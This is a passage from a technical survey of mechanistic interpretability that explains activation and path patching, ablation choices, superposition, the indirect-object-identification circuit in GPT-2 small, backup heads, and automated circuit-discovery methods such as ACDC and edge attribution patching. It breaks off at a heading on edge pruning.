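# From finding minimal circuits in neural networks to training sparse connections into their decompositions

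## Computational graphs, ablation and the first idea of a circuit

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what algorithm a trained neural network carries out. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the network's outputs are good. Because nobody writes the algorithm down, researchers have to recover it from the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate values the network produces on a given input. They usually explain what a network does in terms of circuits. A circuit is a part of the network, small enough to study, that they consider responsible for a particular behavior.

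For several years, researchers found circuits by searching trained networks. They picked a task, such as supplying a name at the end of a sentence, and removed parts of the network until little more remained than the task needed. From 2025 on, several groups instead trained networks, or models fitted to them, to have few connections before picking a task. Both approaches draw on the same ideas, most of which date from 2020 to 2022.

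### The transformer as a graph

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the rest of the computation in a way that much later work has adopted. Each token position has a running total, the residual stream, which begins as the token's vector. Every layer takes its input from the stream through a linear projection and adds its result back in, so the stream at any depth is the original vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. After the last layer, a matrix turns the stream into logits, one score for each possible next token.

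Attention layers and MLP layers compute what is added to each token's vector. An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. Each head moves information from one token's position to another's, and the layer's output is the sum of the heads' outputs. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to the results, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers between the two multiplications are the layer's neurons. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each.

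To draw such a model as a computational graph, researchers make each unit of computation a node and draw a directed edge wherever one node's output feeds another. Since the stream is a sum, a head in layer 9 receives the output of a head in layer 2 directly, as one term among many, so the graph has an edge between them despite the six layers in between. (Elhage and colleagues call the product of the matrices along such a route virtual weights.) Because each node's input is a sum, researchers can also experiment on a single edge by changing one term and leaving the rest alone.

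Researchers choose what counts as a node. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker et al., 2023) lists the common options: whole heads and whole MLP layers, the separate inputs that determine where a head attends and what it copies, individual neurons, or a separate copy of each node for every token position. Its graph for GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges. A coarser graph is easier to search, but a node for an entire MLP layer combines 3,072 neurons, so learning that the node matters explains little.

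### Patching, and three ways to switch a node off

A node's activation may track some property of the input without anything later in the network using it, so researchers change activations and measure the effect on the output. The standard method is activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Researchers first run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations. They then run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one activation, such as the output of one MLP layer, with the saved value. If the logit for "Paris" rises and the one for "Rome" falls, that layer carries information about which landmark the prompt names. They repeat this for every layer. Both prompts are in English, have the same grammar and are completed by a place, so the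 experiment will not detect nodes that process only those shared properties.

The direction of the swap matters because putting a node's corrupted value into the normal run tests whether the node is necessary, while putting its normal value into the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient. Suppose node C fires only if both A and B do. Corrupting either A or B breaks the behaviour, but restoring just one of them doesn't repair it. If C needs only one of the two, corrupting either one does no harm, because the other still activates C, and restoring either one repairs the behaviour. A search that only corrupts one node at a time will therefore miss nodes that back each other up.

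Patching a node changes the input of every node that it feeds. When an edge is patched instead, only the node at the far end of that edge receives the new value, and all the others still receive the original (*Optimal ablation for interpretability*, 2024). Path patching does the same for chosen routes through the graph.

Ablation is the closely related practice of deleting a node's contribution. The deleted value is commonly replaced with zero, the node's average over some set of inputs (mean ablation), or its value on another input (resample ablation). A made-up example shows how much the results can differ. Suppose nodes A and B, with outputs a and b, feed a third unit that computes max(0, a + b − 7), which is the score for the right answer. On the prompt under study, a is 10 and b is 3, so the score is 6. On three comparison prompts, a is 2, 4 and 9, and b is always 3.

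| Replacement value | Score when A is replaced | Score when B is replaced |
|---|---|---|
| None (normal run) | 6 | 6 |
| Zero | 0 | 3 |
| Mean over the comparison prompts (5 for A, 3 for B) | 1 | 6 |
| Value from each comparison prompt, scores averaged | 1.7 | 6 |

The last two rows differ in A's column because mean ablation inserts the average activation, whereas resampling averages the effects of different activations. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) draws this distinction. Only the value 9 exceeds the threshold, so inserting the average, 5, loses its effect. The value 5 also never occurs on any of the prompts. Conmy and colleagues prefer resampling partly because zeros and means can push a network into states that it never reaches in normal use.

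B's column is more troubling. With zero ablation, half the score depends on B. With either of the other methods, B contributes nothing, so a researcher would leave it out of the circuit. Both results are correct, because B supplies a constant that the third unit relies on but no information that varies from prompt to prompt. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) chose mean ablation in *Interpretability in the Wild* because of this distinction. They wanted to remove which name a head was passing on, but keep the fact that it was passing on a name.

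The same thing happens in very small transformers. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) examines a two-layer model compiled from a known program, which computes at each position the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One edge in the model carries only the token positions. These are the same for every input, so resampling the edge changes nothing, but setting it to zero makes the model fail. Conmy and colleagues had counted this edge as part of the true circuit while searching with resampled values, so their search algorithms appeared to miss it. When Miller and colleagues redefined the true circuit to match the ablation, all three algorithms recovered it perfectly. They conclude that a set of prompts does not by itself determine a best circuit, because the ablation partly defines the task.

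### Neurons, features and superposition

How much a computational graph explains depends on what its nodes represent, and the obvious candidate for a small, meaningful node is the single neuron. For *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) spent thousands of hours studying the neurons of InceptionV1, an image classifier, and found many with a clear function, such as detecting curves in one orientation. They also found a neuron that responds to cat faces, fronts of cars and cat legs. The images they generated to activate it as strongly as possible showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, with no shape common to all of them. They call such neurons polysemantic. These neurons make circuits harder to trace, because if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, a single weight stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider separately.

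Language models look worse in this respect. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that researchers had GPT-4 write short explanations for 307,000 neurons in GPT-2. The explanations captured more than half of the variance in activity for only 5,203 neurons, under 2%.

The leading hypothesis for why polysemantic neurons exist is superposition. On this view, a feature is a direction in activation space, and an activation vector is a weighted sum of the directions of the features present. Only n directions can be exactly perpendicular in an n-dimensional space, but many more can be nearly perpendicular. A network that tolerates a little interference between features can therefore store more features than it has neurons, in which case some neurons must take part in representing several features.

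Five features in two dimensions illustrate the tradeoff. Their directions are spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. When one feature is active at strength 1, the reading is 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) along each neighbouring direction and −0.81 along the other two. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero leaves only the active feature above zero. But when two features that are not neighbours are both active at strength 1, their vectors add up to one that points along the feature between them. The same procedure then leaves only that inactive feature above zero and removes both active ones. The scheme therefore works only if features rarely occur together.

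In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress artificial features into fewer dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always active, the networks stored the most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, the networks stored more of them, at oblique angles. This shows that superposition can arise from ordinary training. The experiments don't establish how much of it there is in a large language model, and Elhage and colleagues say they don't know which of their findings carry over.

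If activations are sums of a few directions drawn from a long list, researchers can try to recover the list with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network trained on the activations x of a model whose own weights stay fixed. An encoder computes a vector of latents, f = max(0, Ex + c), with many more entries than x, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from them as x̂ = Df + d. Training minimises the squared error between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the sum of the latents, and the penalty drives most of them to zero. For example, an SAE with 20,000 latents might rebuild a vector of 768 numbers using only fifty of them. Each latent's column in D is its direction in the model's activation space, and researchers name the latent by looking at the texts that activate it.

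The training objective doesn't measure whether a latent is meaningful, so we have to check case by case whether each one counts as a feature. The reconstructed activation also never exactly equals the original, and the error can contain information the model uses. Finally, an SAE describes activations at one place in the network and doesn't show how one layer's latents produce the next layer's. The transcoder, a variant that imitates an MLP layer instead of reconstructing its output, addresses that gap.

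### The circuit of 2020, and how it narrowed

Olah and colleagues defined a circuit as a subgraph of a network whose nodes are features (neurons, or directions formed from several neurons) and whose edges are the weights between them in adjacent layers. Their evidence came largely from reading those weights. A curve detector in InceptionV1 gets its input from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer. Its weights from detectors with a similar orientation are positive and arranged along the curve, while its weights from detectors facing the opposite way are negative. A car detector has positive weights from window features at the top of its field of view and from wheel features at the bottom. To test their account of the curve detector, Olah and colleagues set its weights by hand to follow that account, and the result closely imitated the original neurons.

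This definition doesn't include a task, a list of inputs, or a score that the subgraph has to reach. The weights between two features are the same for every input image, so a circuit in this sense is a fixed part of the network. It doesn't have to be minimal either. Olah and colleagues mention a long tail of weaker connections into the curve detectors, which they set aside as secondary. They also concede that a claim about a dozen features is much smaller than a claim about what the whole model does.

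The definition narrowed when researchers turned to language models. Wang and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. Its nodes are components such as attention heads, which they note is coarser than the earlier notion. Conmy and colleagues later specified a task as a set of prompts on which the model's predictions show a pattern, together with a matching set on which they do not. In 2026, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, by Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, defined a circuit operationally, as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on the target task. The paper adds that this definition intentionally depends on the method.

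Researchers made this change for a practical reason. They had explained some tiny models on all of their training inputs, but could not do the same for language models, so they turned to single, well-defined tasks. The resulting explanation holds only for the prompts used to find it. The change also gave the search a natural goal, the smallest subgraph that preserves the behaviour, although Heimersheim and Nanda point out that published circuits are usually not claimed to be the smallest. Researchers test only whether the parts together are sufficient for the behaviour.

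### The right answer and the same method

A subgraph can score as well as the full model when everything else is ablated, without reaching the answer the same way. Wang and colleagues give a simple example in which a model has two identical parallel routes to the answer, either of which is enough. A circuit containing only one route gets a full score but leaves out half of the mechanism.

Researchers who train a sparse substitute for part of a model and study that instead face a broader worry, that the substitute may match the model's behaviour by a different method. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares the problem to sorting algorithms, which can put a list in the same order by different steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports an example from a toy model of Boolean logic whose true workings are known. The trained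 substitute replaced a multi-step computation with a sum of single-step shortcuts, and its behaviour still matched the model's.

Conversely, circuits that look different can do the same thing. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models, varying only how common the tokens in the prompts were. The circuits had different edges. Yet in all but the smallest model, the edges that most of them shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance, and edges found only for one group of prompts also helped on the others. Comparing two circuits edge by edge is therefore a poor test of whether they describe the same mechanism.

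Researchers have used the word "faithfulness" for both questions. Wang and colleagues use it for how close the circuit's score is to the full model's, and Miller and colleagues for how close the outputs are. Olah uses it to mean that the mechanism is the same. It is clearer to call a matching score "task performance" and reserve "faithfulness" for a matching mechanism. Measuring task performance takes one run per prompt. Wang and colleagues propose a harder test for faithfulness, which is to knock out the same nodes in the circuit and in the full model and check whether the two still agree, for every possible choice of nodes. A circuit of 26 nodes has about 67 million such choices, so in practice they could only test a sample.

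## Path patching and the circuit for indirect object identification

The 26-node circuit that Wang and colleagues tested in this way is part of GPT-2 small and explains how the model performs indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". A simple rule gives the right answer: find the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one left over. Wang and colleagues chose the task partly because they could look for this rule in the network. Miller and colleagues call the IOI circuit the most studied circuit in any language model. Conmy and colleagues later used it as a target for automated search, and researchers were still using a simplified version of the task in 2026.

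### The task, the score and the comparison prompts

Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 sentence templates, filled with random first names, places and objects. Each of these is a single token, so prompts from the same template align token by token.

The main score is the logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one. It averages 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". The model ranks the correct name above the repeated one on 99.3% of prompts, but gives it an average probability of only 49%. The logit difference measures the choice between the two names and ignores other continuations, so it leaves out whatever makes the model produce a name in the first place.

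To knock out a head, they replace its output with its average over a second set of prompts, called ABC. These use the same templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Susan gave a drink to". Every IOI prompt repeats a name, so an average over the IOI prompts would still encode that repetition, which is the information the task requires. They also average within each template, because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a noun in another.

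### How path patching works

Knocking out a head shows that it matters, but not which later components depend on it. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to measure the effect of one head, the sender, on a chosen receiver. The receiver can be the logits or one of the inputs of a later head. A head has three such inputs. It matches a query from the current position against a key from each earlier position to decide how much to attend there, and then copies over those positions' values. The procedure has three stages:

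1. Run the model on an IOI prompt and on its ABC counterpart, and save every head's output from both runs.
2. Run the IOI prompt again. Freeze every head at its saved IOI output, except the sender, whose output is swapped for the ABC one. Let the MLP layers recompute, and record what the receiver's input would now be.
3. Run the IOI prompt a last time, with the recorded value in place of the receiver's input. Let everything after the receiver respond normally, and measure the change in the logit difference.

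Freezing the other heads in the second stage separates direct from indirect effects. Suppose a sender adds 2 to the logit difference by itself, and a later head adds 1 more only when it receives the sender's signal. Ordinary activation patching of the sender lowers the logit difference by 3. Freezing the later head reduces the drop to 2, which is the sender's direct effect on the output. Making the later head the receiver isolates the remaining 1. An effect is "direct" if the signal passes through no other attention head, though it may still pass through MLP layers.

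### Tracing the circuit back from the output

Wang and colleagues started with the logits as the receiver and tried every head as the sender. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, both numbers counted from zero) lowered the logit difference most. These heads attend mainly to the correct name, and the more they attend to a name, the more they raise its logit. Wang and colleagues called them Name Movers. To check that these heads copy names in general, they passed the vectors of many different names through each head's value and output matrices. The input name was among the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the logit of the name they attend to.

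To find out why the Name Movers attend to Mary rather than John, the next round of path patching used their queries as the receiver. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 had the largest effects. Patching all four together moved the Name Movers' attention towards the first "John", so these heads normally suppress it. They attend to the second "John", and a further round of patching, on their values, showed that the information there arrives by two routes. Some heads attend from the second "John" back to the first. Others are induction heads, which continue repeated sequences by attending from a recurring token to whatever followed it last time. The induction heads rely on heads in earlier layers that record, at each token, which token came before it.

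| Class | Heads | Active at | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | Signal that the name has occurred before |
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | token after the first "John" | Mark that token as preceded by "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | Send the same signal as the Duplicate Token heads, using those marks |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | last token | Turn the Name Movers' attention away from "John" |
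| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | last token | Raise the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | last token | Lower the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | last token | Take over when the Name Movers are missing |

The S-Inhibition heads could be passing on the name to avoid or its position in the sentence. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with their outputs on altered prompts, in which the position, the name or both were wrong. The resulting logit differences fit 2.31p + 0.99t, where p is 1 for the right position and −1 for the wrong one, and t is 1, 0 or −1 for the right, an unrelated or the opposite name. The heads therefore mostly pass on the position. With both parts inverted, the logit difference was −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

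If the model finds the answer by detecting repetition, repeating the correct name should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses, and the model ranked the wrong name above the correct one on 23.4% of prompts, up from 0.7%. The rate was 0.4% when the inserted sentence was about John instead, so the extra text alone did not cause the increase. They concede that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

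The explanation covers only attention heads. Wang and colleagues left all the MLP layers running, and when they knocked out every MLP layer after the first, the logit difference dropped to −1.1. They report that the circuit contains 1.1% of the model, counting each head separately at every token position. The circuit includes 26 of the model's 144 heads, or 18%.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

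Wang and colleagues assembled this circuit by hand, then tested it against three criteria. M is the full model, C is the circuit, and F(C) is the average logit difference when every head outside C is knocked out. C∖K is the circuit with a set of heads K removed.

They call a circuit C faithful if its task score F(C) is close to the full model's score F(M), so that |F(M) − F(C)| is small. They found a gap of 0.46, which means the circuit reaches 87% of the model's score.

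Completeness requires the circuit C and the full model M to score similarly when the same heads K are knocked out of both, so |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| must be small for every subset K of C. A circuit that contains only one of two parallel routes fails when K is that route, because the circuit is then empty while the model still works. Wang and colleagues tried random sets and whole classes of heads, and the gaps stayed small. Then they built K one head at a time, choosing heads to maximize the gap, which reached 3.09, nearly the model's entire score. The resulting sets mix heads from several classes, and the researchers could not say what the circuit was missing.

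Minimality requires that, for every head v in C, there is some set K of other heads for which |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large. A head can therefore be redundant in the intact circuit, as long as it matters once certain others are removed. For most heads, K was the rest of the head's own class. For example, with the other three S-Inhibition heads removed, also removing 8.10 lowered the score from 1.01 to 0.24. Every head passed, but the threshold was only 1% of the model's score. Backup heads 9.0 and 11.9 barely cleared it, each lowering the score from 0.45 to 0.41 when removed after all the Name Movers and negative heads. The formula also ignores the direction of the change, so Name Mover 9.6 passed even though removing it raised the score from 1.91 to 2.11.

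Minimality in this sense excludes heads that do nothing, but it doesn't rule out a smaller circuit that matches the score. Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a simpler one that has no backup or negative heads, and only two induction and two Duplicate Token heads. The simpler circuit has 13 heads, half as many, yet its score was closer to the full model's, with a gap of 0.1 instead of 0.46. A search for the smallest subgraph that preserves the score would select the smaller circuit. Its only weakness was completeness. When they removed random sets or whole classes of heads, the model's performance held up much better than the 13-head circuit's, although both circuits failed about equally on the hardest sets for K.

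### Averages, and a stricter test

Miller and colleagues found that small changes in method changed the 87% score a lot. It rose when they knocked out edges instead of whole nodes, and fell when they used values from single ABC prompts instead of averages. Wang and colleagues had specified their circuit by its edges and token positions, so the closest test of their hypothesis removes every edge outside the circuit. The median score on that test was well over 100%. Scores also varied widely between prompts, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent, presumably where the full model's logit difference was close to zero.

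Averaging the logit difference can hide such variation, because a circuit that overshoots on one prompt and undershoots on the next may match the model overall. The close match of the 13-head circuit may partly result from such cancellation, between heads as well as between prompts. Removing just the two negative heads from the larger circuit raises its score to 4.07, above the model's 3.56, so leaving them out can offset the loss of heads that help.

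In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023), Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues raise the cancellation problem and offer a more general method that compares outputs prompt by prompt. Their hypotheses are sets of paths from input to output that are supposed to matter. To test a hypothesis, they rewrite the network so that each path has its own copy of the input, then feed a different input to all the paths outside the set.

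In a two-layer network that computes f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x, the input x appears four times, once for each path. To test the claim that f₁ doesn't use f₀'s output, we change only the first x, which corresponds to the path through both f₀ and f₁. With f₀(x) = 2x, f₁(u) = max(0, u − 4) and an original input of 3, the network returns 5 + 6 + 3 = 14. Changing the first copy to 1 gives 1 + 6 + 3 = 10, which leaves a difference of 4 unexplained. Changing all four copies gives 3, a total difference of 11. The claim therefore explains 1 − 4/11, or 64%, of the effect. On a real dataset, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues average the unexplained differences and the total differences over many pairs of inputs before dividing. They measure each difference as an absolute value or another distance, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel.

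They applied this test to the standard account of induction heads, in a two-layer transformer without MLP layers. In that account, the induction head takes its query and value straight from the tokens and its key from a single previous-token head. Those paths explained only 28.2% of what the two induction heads contributed. Adding routes through other first-layer heads and allowing matches of up to three tokens raised this to 55.2%. It reached 73.5% when they also allowed for one head's tendency to repeat earlier tokens whether or not the context matched.

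The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so researchers can test an existing hypothesis on a large model but can't check every path. Even a perfect score would show only that the chosen paths are sufficient. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a network whose output is the majority vote of identical components. If there are five components, any three explain 100% of the behaviour. A smallest perfect circuit therefore omits two components that work exactly like the other three, and there are ten such circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues suspect that their interchangeable copying circuits have a similar cause, and they warn against treating any one result as *the* circuit for a task.

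### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues ran into this problem when they checked whether they had missed any Name Movers. The logit difference fell by only 5% when they knocked out all three, though they had expected the behaviour to collapse. When they repeated path patching on the damaged model, they found that other heads had taken over. They labelled eight of these heads Backup Name Movers, using a cutoff they describe as arbitrary. Four behave much like ordinary Name Movers, and the other four attend partly or mainly to the repeated name.

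The eight backup heads are only part of the repair. After the knockout, the negative heads also compensate by lowering the correct name's logit less, and head 10.7 begins to raise it. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), backup heads copy names and compensate by attending more to the correct one, whereas negative heads suppress names and compensate by attending less to it. In *Mechanistic Tomography*, Erramilli (2026) reproduced the backup effect and tried to predict the results of new ablations from earlier ones. Of the three interactions between groups of heads that he tested, the one between Name Movers and Negative Name Movers improved the predictions most.

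Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the backup heads' role more closely. On their prompts, removing the Name Movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backup heads' direct contribution roughly tripled, from 0.57 to 1.68. When they held the backup heads at their ordinary outputs, so that the heads could not respond to the damage, the logit difference dropped by about 0.6. Removing the Name Movers and the backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

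The figure of 0.57 shows that the backup heads were already contributing before anything was removed. This weakens the argument that a circuit should leave them out because they act only after damage and so play no part in the intact model. The argument also fails if the circuit is meant to predict interventions, since somebody who knew only the 13-head circuit would expect the model to fail without its Name Movers.

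Backup heads are hard to find by measuring the intact model. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as a head that does nothing, so no score based on those measurements can distinguish them. Their method ranks heads by how much their ablation effect grows after the Name Movers are removed. It ranked a documented backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score based on the intact model. To use it, researchers must already know which heads to remove.

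They also reran the completeness test with K fixed as the three Name Movers. The gap between circuit and model was 0.47 without backup heads and 0.30 for the hand-built circuit Wang and colleagues documented, which includes every backup head they had identified. Even that circuit leaves some of the model's response unexplained. Adding the eight heads ranked highest in the new study to the circuit without backups brought the gap to 0.24.

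Wang and colleagues guessed that the redundancy came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network, but did not know whether it occurred beyond this task. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single heads on ordinary training text and found compensation in several model families and sizes. The compensation was usually partial, but it varied greatly between prompts and sometimes exceeded the original effect. Some of it came from the final normalisation step, which rescales the output after an ablation, so not every case of repair involves a spare component.

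When a circuit has spare components, automated searches are likely to miss some of them. Conmy and colleagues built a one-layer transformer containing an OR gate, 1 − max(0, 1 − x − y), which needs only one of its two inputs to output 1. None of the three automated methods they tested recovered both inputs. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) reports the same failure in later methods and proposes combining a search that corrupts a working run with one that repairs a corrupted run.

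## Automated circuit discovery: removing edges one by one and learning edge masks

Wang and colleagues traced the IOI circuit by hand, deciding after each round of patching what to examine next. Conmy and colleagues noticed that several groups had worked in much the same way. Each group picked a behaviour, a set of prompts and a score, decided how finely to divide the model into nodes, and patched repeatedly until only the parts that mattered were left. Conmy and colleagues automated the patching with an algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). Researchers still have to make the earlier choices and work out what the surviving nodes do.

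### Deleting edges one at a time

ACDC needs a computational graph G, a set of prompts, a corrupted counterpart for each prompt, and a threshold τ. To evaluate a subgraph H, it runs the model on the original prompts but gives every edge outside H its value from the corrupted run. It then compares the resulting predictions with the full model's using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For the full model's next-token probabilities p and the subgraph's probabilities q, this is the sum of p log(p/q) over all tokens. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. The search has four steps:

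1. Start with H equal to the whole graph, and sort the nodes from the output back to the input.
2. At the current node, remove one incoming edge and compute the new KL divergence from the full model.
3. If the divergence has risen by less than τ, delete the edge permanently. Otherwise put it back. Repeat for the node's other incoming edges.
4. Move on to the next node, and stop after the last one.

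Working backwards from the output saves work. Once a node has lost all its outgoing edges, it can no longer affect the output, so its incoming edges are removed too.

The threshold τ limits how much each deletion can increase the divergence, but not the total increase. When Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC on a 410-million-parameter model from Pythia, a family of open language models, they set τ to about 0.00025. After about 77,000 deletions, the remaining circuit had a divergence of 0.29, more than a thousand times the threshold. A higher τ gives a smaller circuit, but it may not be the smallest one with that divergence, because ACDC never reconsiders a deleted edge.

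Conmy and colleagues built an OR gate that shows how much the order of deletion can matter. Its output is the sum of its two inputs, capped at 1. Suppose the inputs come from nodes A and B, which each output 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 and a single wrong answer 0.1 when the gate outputs 1, and gives each 0.5 when the gate outputs 0. The divergence between these predictions is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37.

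Let τ be 0.05. If the search tests A's edge first, the gate still outputs 1 because of B, so the divergence stays at zero and the search deletes the edge. Removing B's edge next would drop the gate's output to 0 and raise the divergence by 0.37, so B's edge stays. If the search tests B's edge first, it deletes that edge and keeps A's. Lowering τ doesn't help, since the first deletion doesn't change the divergence. By default, ACDC goes from later layers to earlier ones and from higher-numbered heads to lower-numbered ones, so for two heads in the same layer, their arbitrary numbering determines which one stays in the circuit.

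### The Greater-Than circuit and the failures

ACDC's best-known result is on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small tends to complete with a number above 17. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found a circuit for this task by hand. On 100 prompts, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the manual circuit, and they included all five of its component types.

However, ACDC returned only about a quarter of the 262 edges in the manual circuit that Conmy and colleagues reconstructed. They warn that hand-built circuits probably contain superfluous edges and lack important ones, so it is hard to say how many of the 194 omissions are errors.

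The 68-edge run also used one particular threshold and one particular score, the probability of valid endings minus that of invalid ones. To test ACDC more broadly, Conmy and colleagues varied the threshold τ and measured how well the search separated edges inside the manual circuit from edges outside it. They reported the area under the ROC curve (AUC), where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The AUC on this task was 0.85 with KL divergence but only 0.46 with the score from the 68-edge run, although their way of interpolating between thresholds was pessimistic.

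No score worked best on every task. On a task about completing Python documentation, KL divergence and the task's own score did about equally well. On IOI, KL divergence did better than the logit difference. One run there returned nine heads, all among the 26 in the manual circuit, but missed the Negative Name Movers. ACDC recovered them at a much lower threshold, in a subgraph of 443 edges that also included several heads outside the manual circuit. When Conmy and colleagues scored subgraphs by logit difference, no threshold recovered the negative heads, because these heads lower the score and deleting them looks like an improvement.

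Maximising the logit difference can also produce a circuit that does the task better than the model. Some small subgraphs reached values above 15, compared with 4.11 for GPT-2 small on the same prompts. Conmy and colleagues tried rewarding subgraphs for matching the model's logit difference instead, but this was unstable. In one run with an early version of ACDC, the subgraph's logit difference swung between 1.5 and 5.0, and whether ACDC removed an edge depended on whether that value was above or below the model's at the time. They recommend KL divergence as the least flawed option they tried.

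ACDC is also slow because it reruns the model on the prompts for every edge. The nine-head search, which treated each head as a single node, took eight minutes on one GPU. Searches on the finer graph sometimes took several hours.

### Estimating every edge at once

Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces these separate experiments with an estimate. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, approximate the effect of patching an edge from u to v as

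(u's output on the corrupted prompt − u's output on the original) · (gradient of the score with respect to v's input).

The gradient is the rate at which the score changes as v's input changes. Two forward passes give all the outputs and one backward pass gives all the gradients, however many edges the graph has. The researcher then keeps the edges with the largest estimated effects. Syed and colleagues recovered known circuits with a higher average AUC across the tasks they tried than earlier methods, including ACDC.

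The estimate is exact only if the score changes linearly between the two values. In the OR example, when both parents output 1, a small change to either has no effect on the gate, so both gradients are zero and EAP gives neither edge any importance. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of the field, describes a later version by Hanna and colleagues that integrates gradients, averaging them along a path between the corrupted and the original input. If A and B rise together from 0 to 1, the gate's output rises during the first half of the path and stays flat during the second. Each parent then gets an average gradient of one half, so in this simple case the averaged version detects both edges.

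### Minimality becomes a loss term

Researchers can use gradient descent to select the whole subgraph at once, instead of testing edges in sequence or ranking them separately. They attach an adjustable number, called a mask, to each part of the model. They then freeze the model's weights and train the masks to preserve the behaviour while keeping as few parts as possible.

Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, developed a method of this kind before ACDC to test whether BERT, an earlier language model, encodes grammatical information. Researchers usually test this by training a small classifier on a model's activations, but the classifier itself may learn the grammar. Cao and colleagues instead looked for a subnetwork of BERT that could do the task with all of BERT's other weights set to zero.

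Keeping or removing a weight is a yes-or-no choice, whereas gradient descent needs something it can change gradually. Cao and colleagues gave each mask a trainable parameter θ. To draw a value for the mask, they add random noise to θ, squash the result to a number between 0 and 1, stretch that range to run from −0.1 to 1.1, and clip anything outside 0 and 1. A value of 0.05 becomes −0.04 and ends up at 0, while 0.95 becomes 1.04 and ends up at 1. The mask can therefore land exactly on 0 or 1, and yet training can shift the odds smoothly. They minimised

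(average task loss of the masked model) + λ · (average probability that a mask is not zero).

The second term adds minimality to the training objective, and λ sets its weight. Cao and colleagues kept λ at zero for the first quarter of training, raised it steadily over the next half, and then held it fixed.

On dependency parsing, which means working out which word in a sentence depends on which, the subnetworks scored 86.9, compared with 76.7 for a classifier with one hidden layer. On a version of BERT with randomised weights, where there was nothing to find, the subnetwork scored 30.8 at recognising names of people and places, and the classifier scored 53.3. The masks were therefore worse at learning the task from scratch, as intended.

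But training a mask can itself teach a network to do a task. When Cao and colleagues randomised everything in BERT except the vectors for individual words, the subnetwork they found by training masks labelled 87.5% of parts of speech correctly, not far below the 93.4% reached by a subnetwork of the trained model. This is partly because many words have only one likely part of speech, and because they trained a small output layer alongside the masks. Even so, a high score after pruning doesn't show that the original model was using the surviving subnetwork.

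Conmy and colleagues adapted this method, subnetwork probing, to circuit discovery. They dropped the output layer, replaced the task loss with KL divergence from the full model, and used the masks to blend each component's original activation with its corrupted one. With KL divergence, subnetwork probing recovered manual circuits slightly less well than ACDC on all three tasks they compared. They also shuffled a model's weights so that it could no longer do its task, then searched it for subgraphs that imitated the original model. Subnetwork probing had some success at this, especially with zero ablation, which they took as a sign that the method is somewhat more prone than ACDC to finding circuits that don't exist.

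### Edge Pruning

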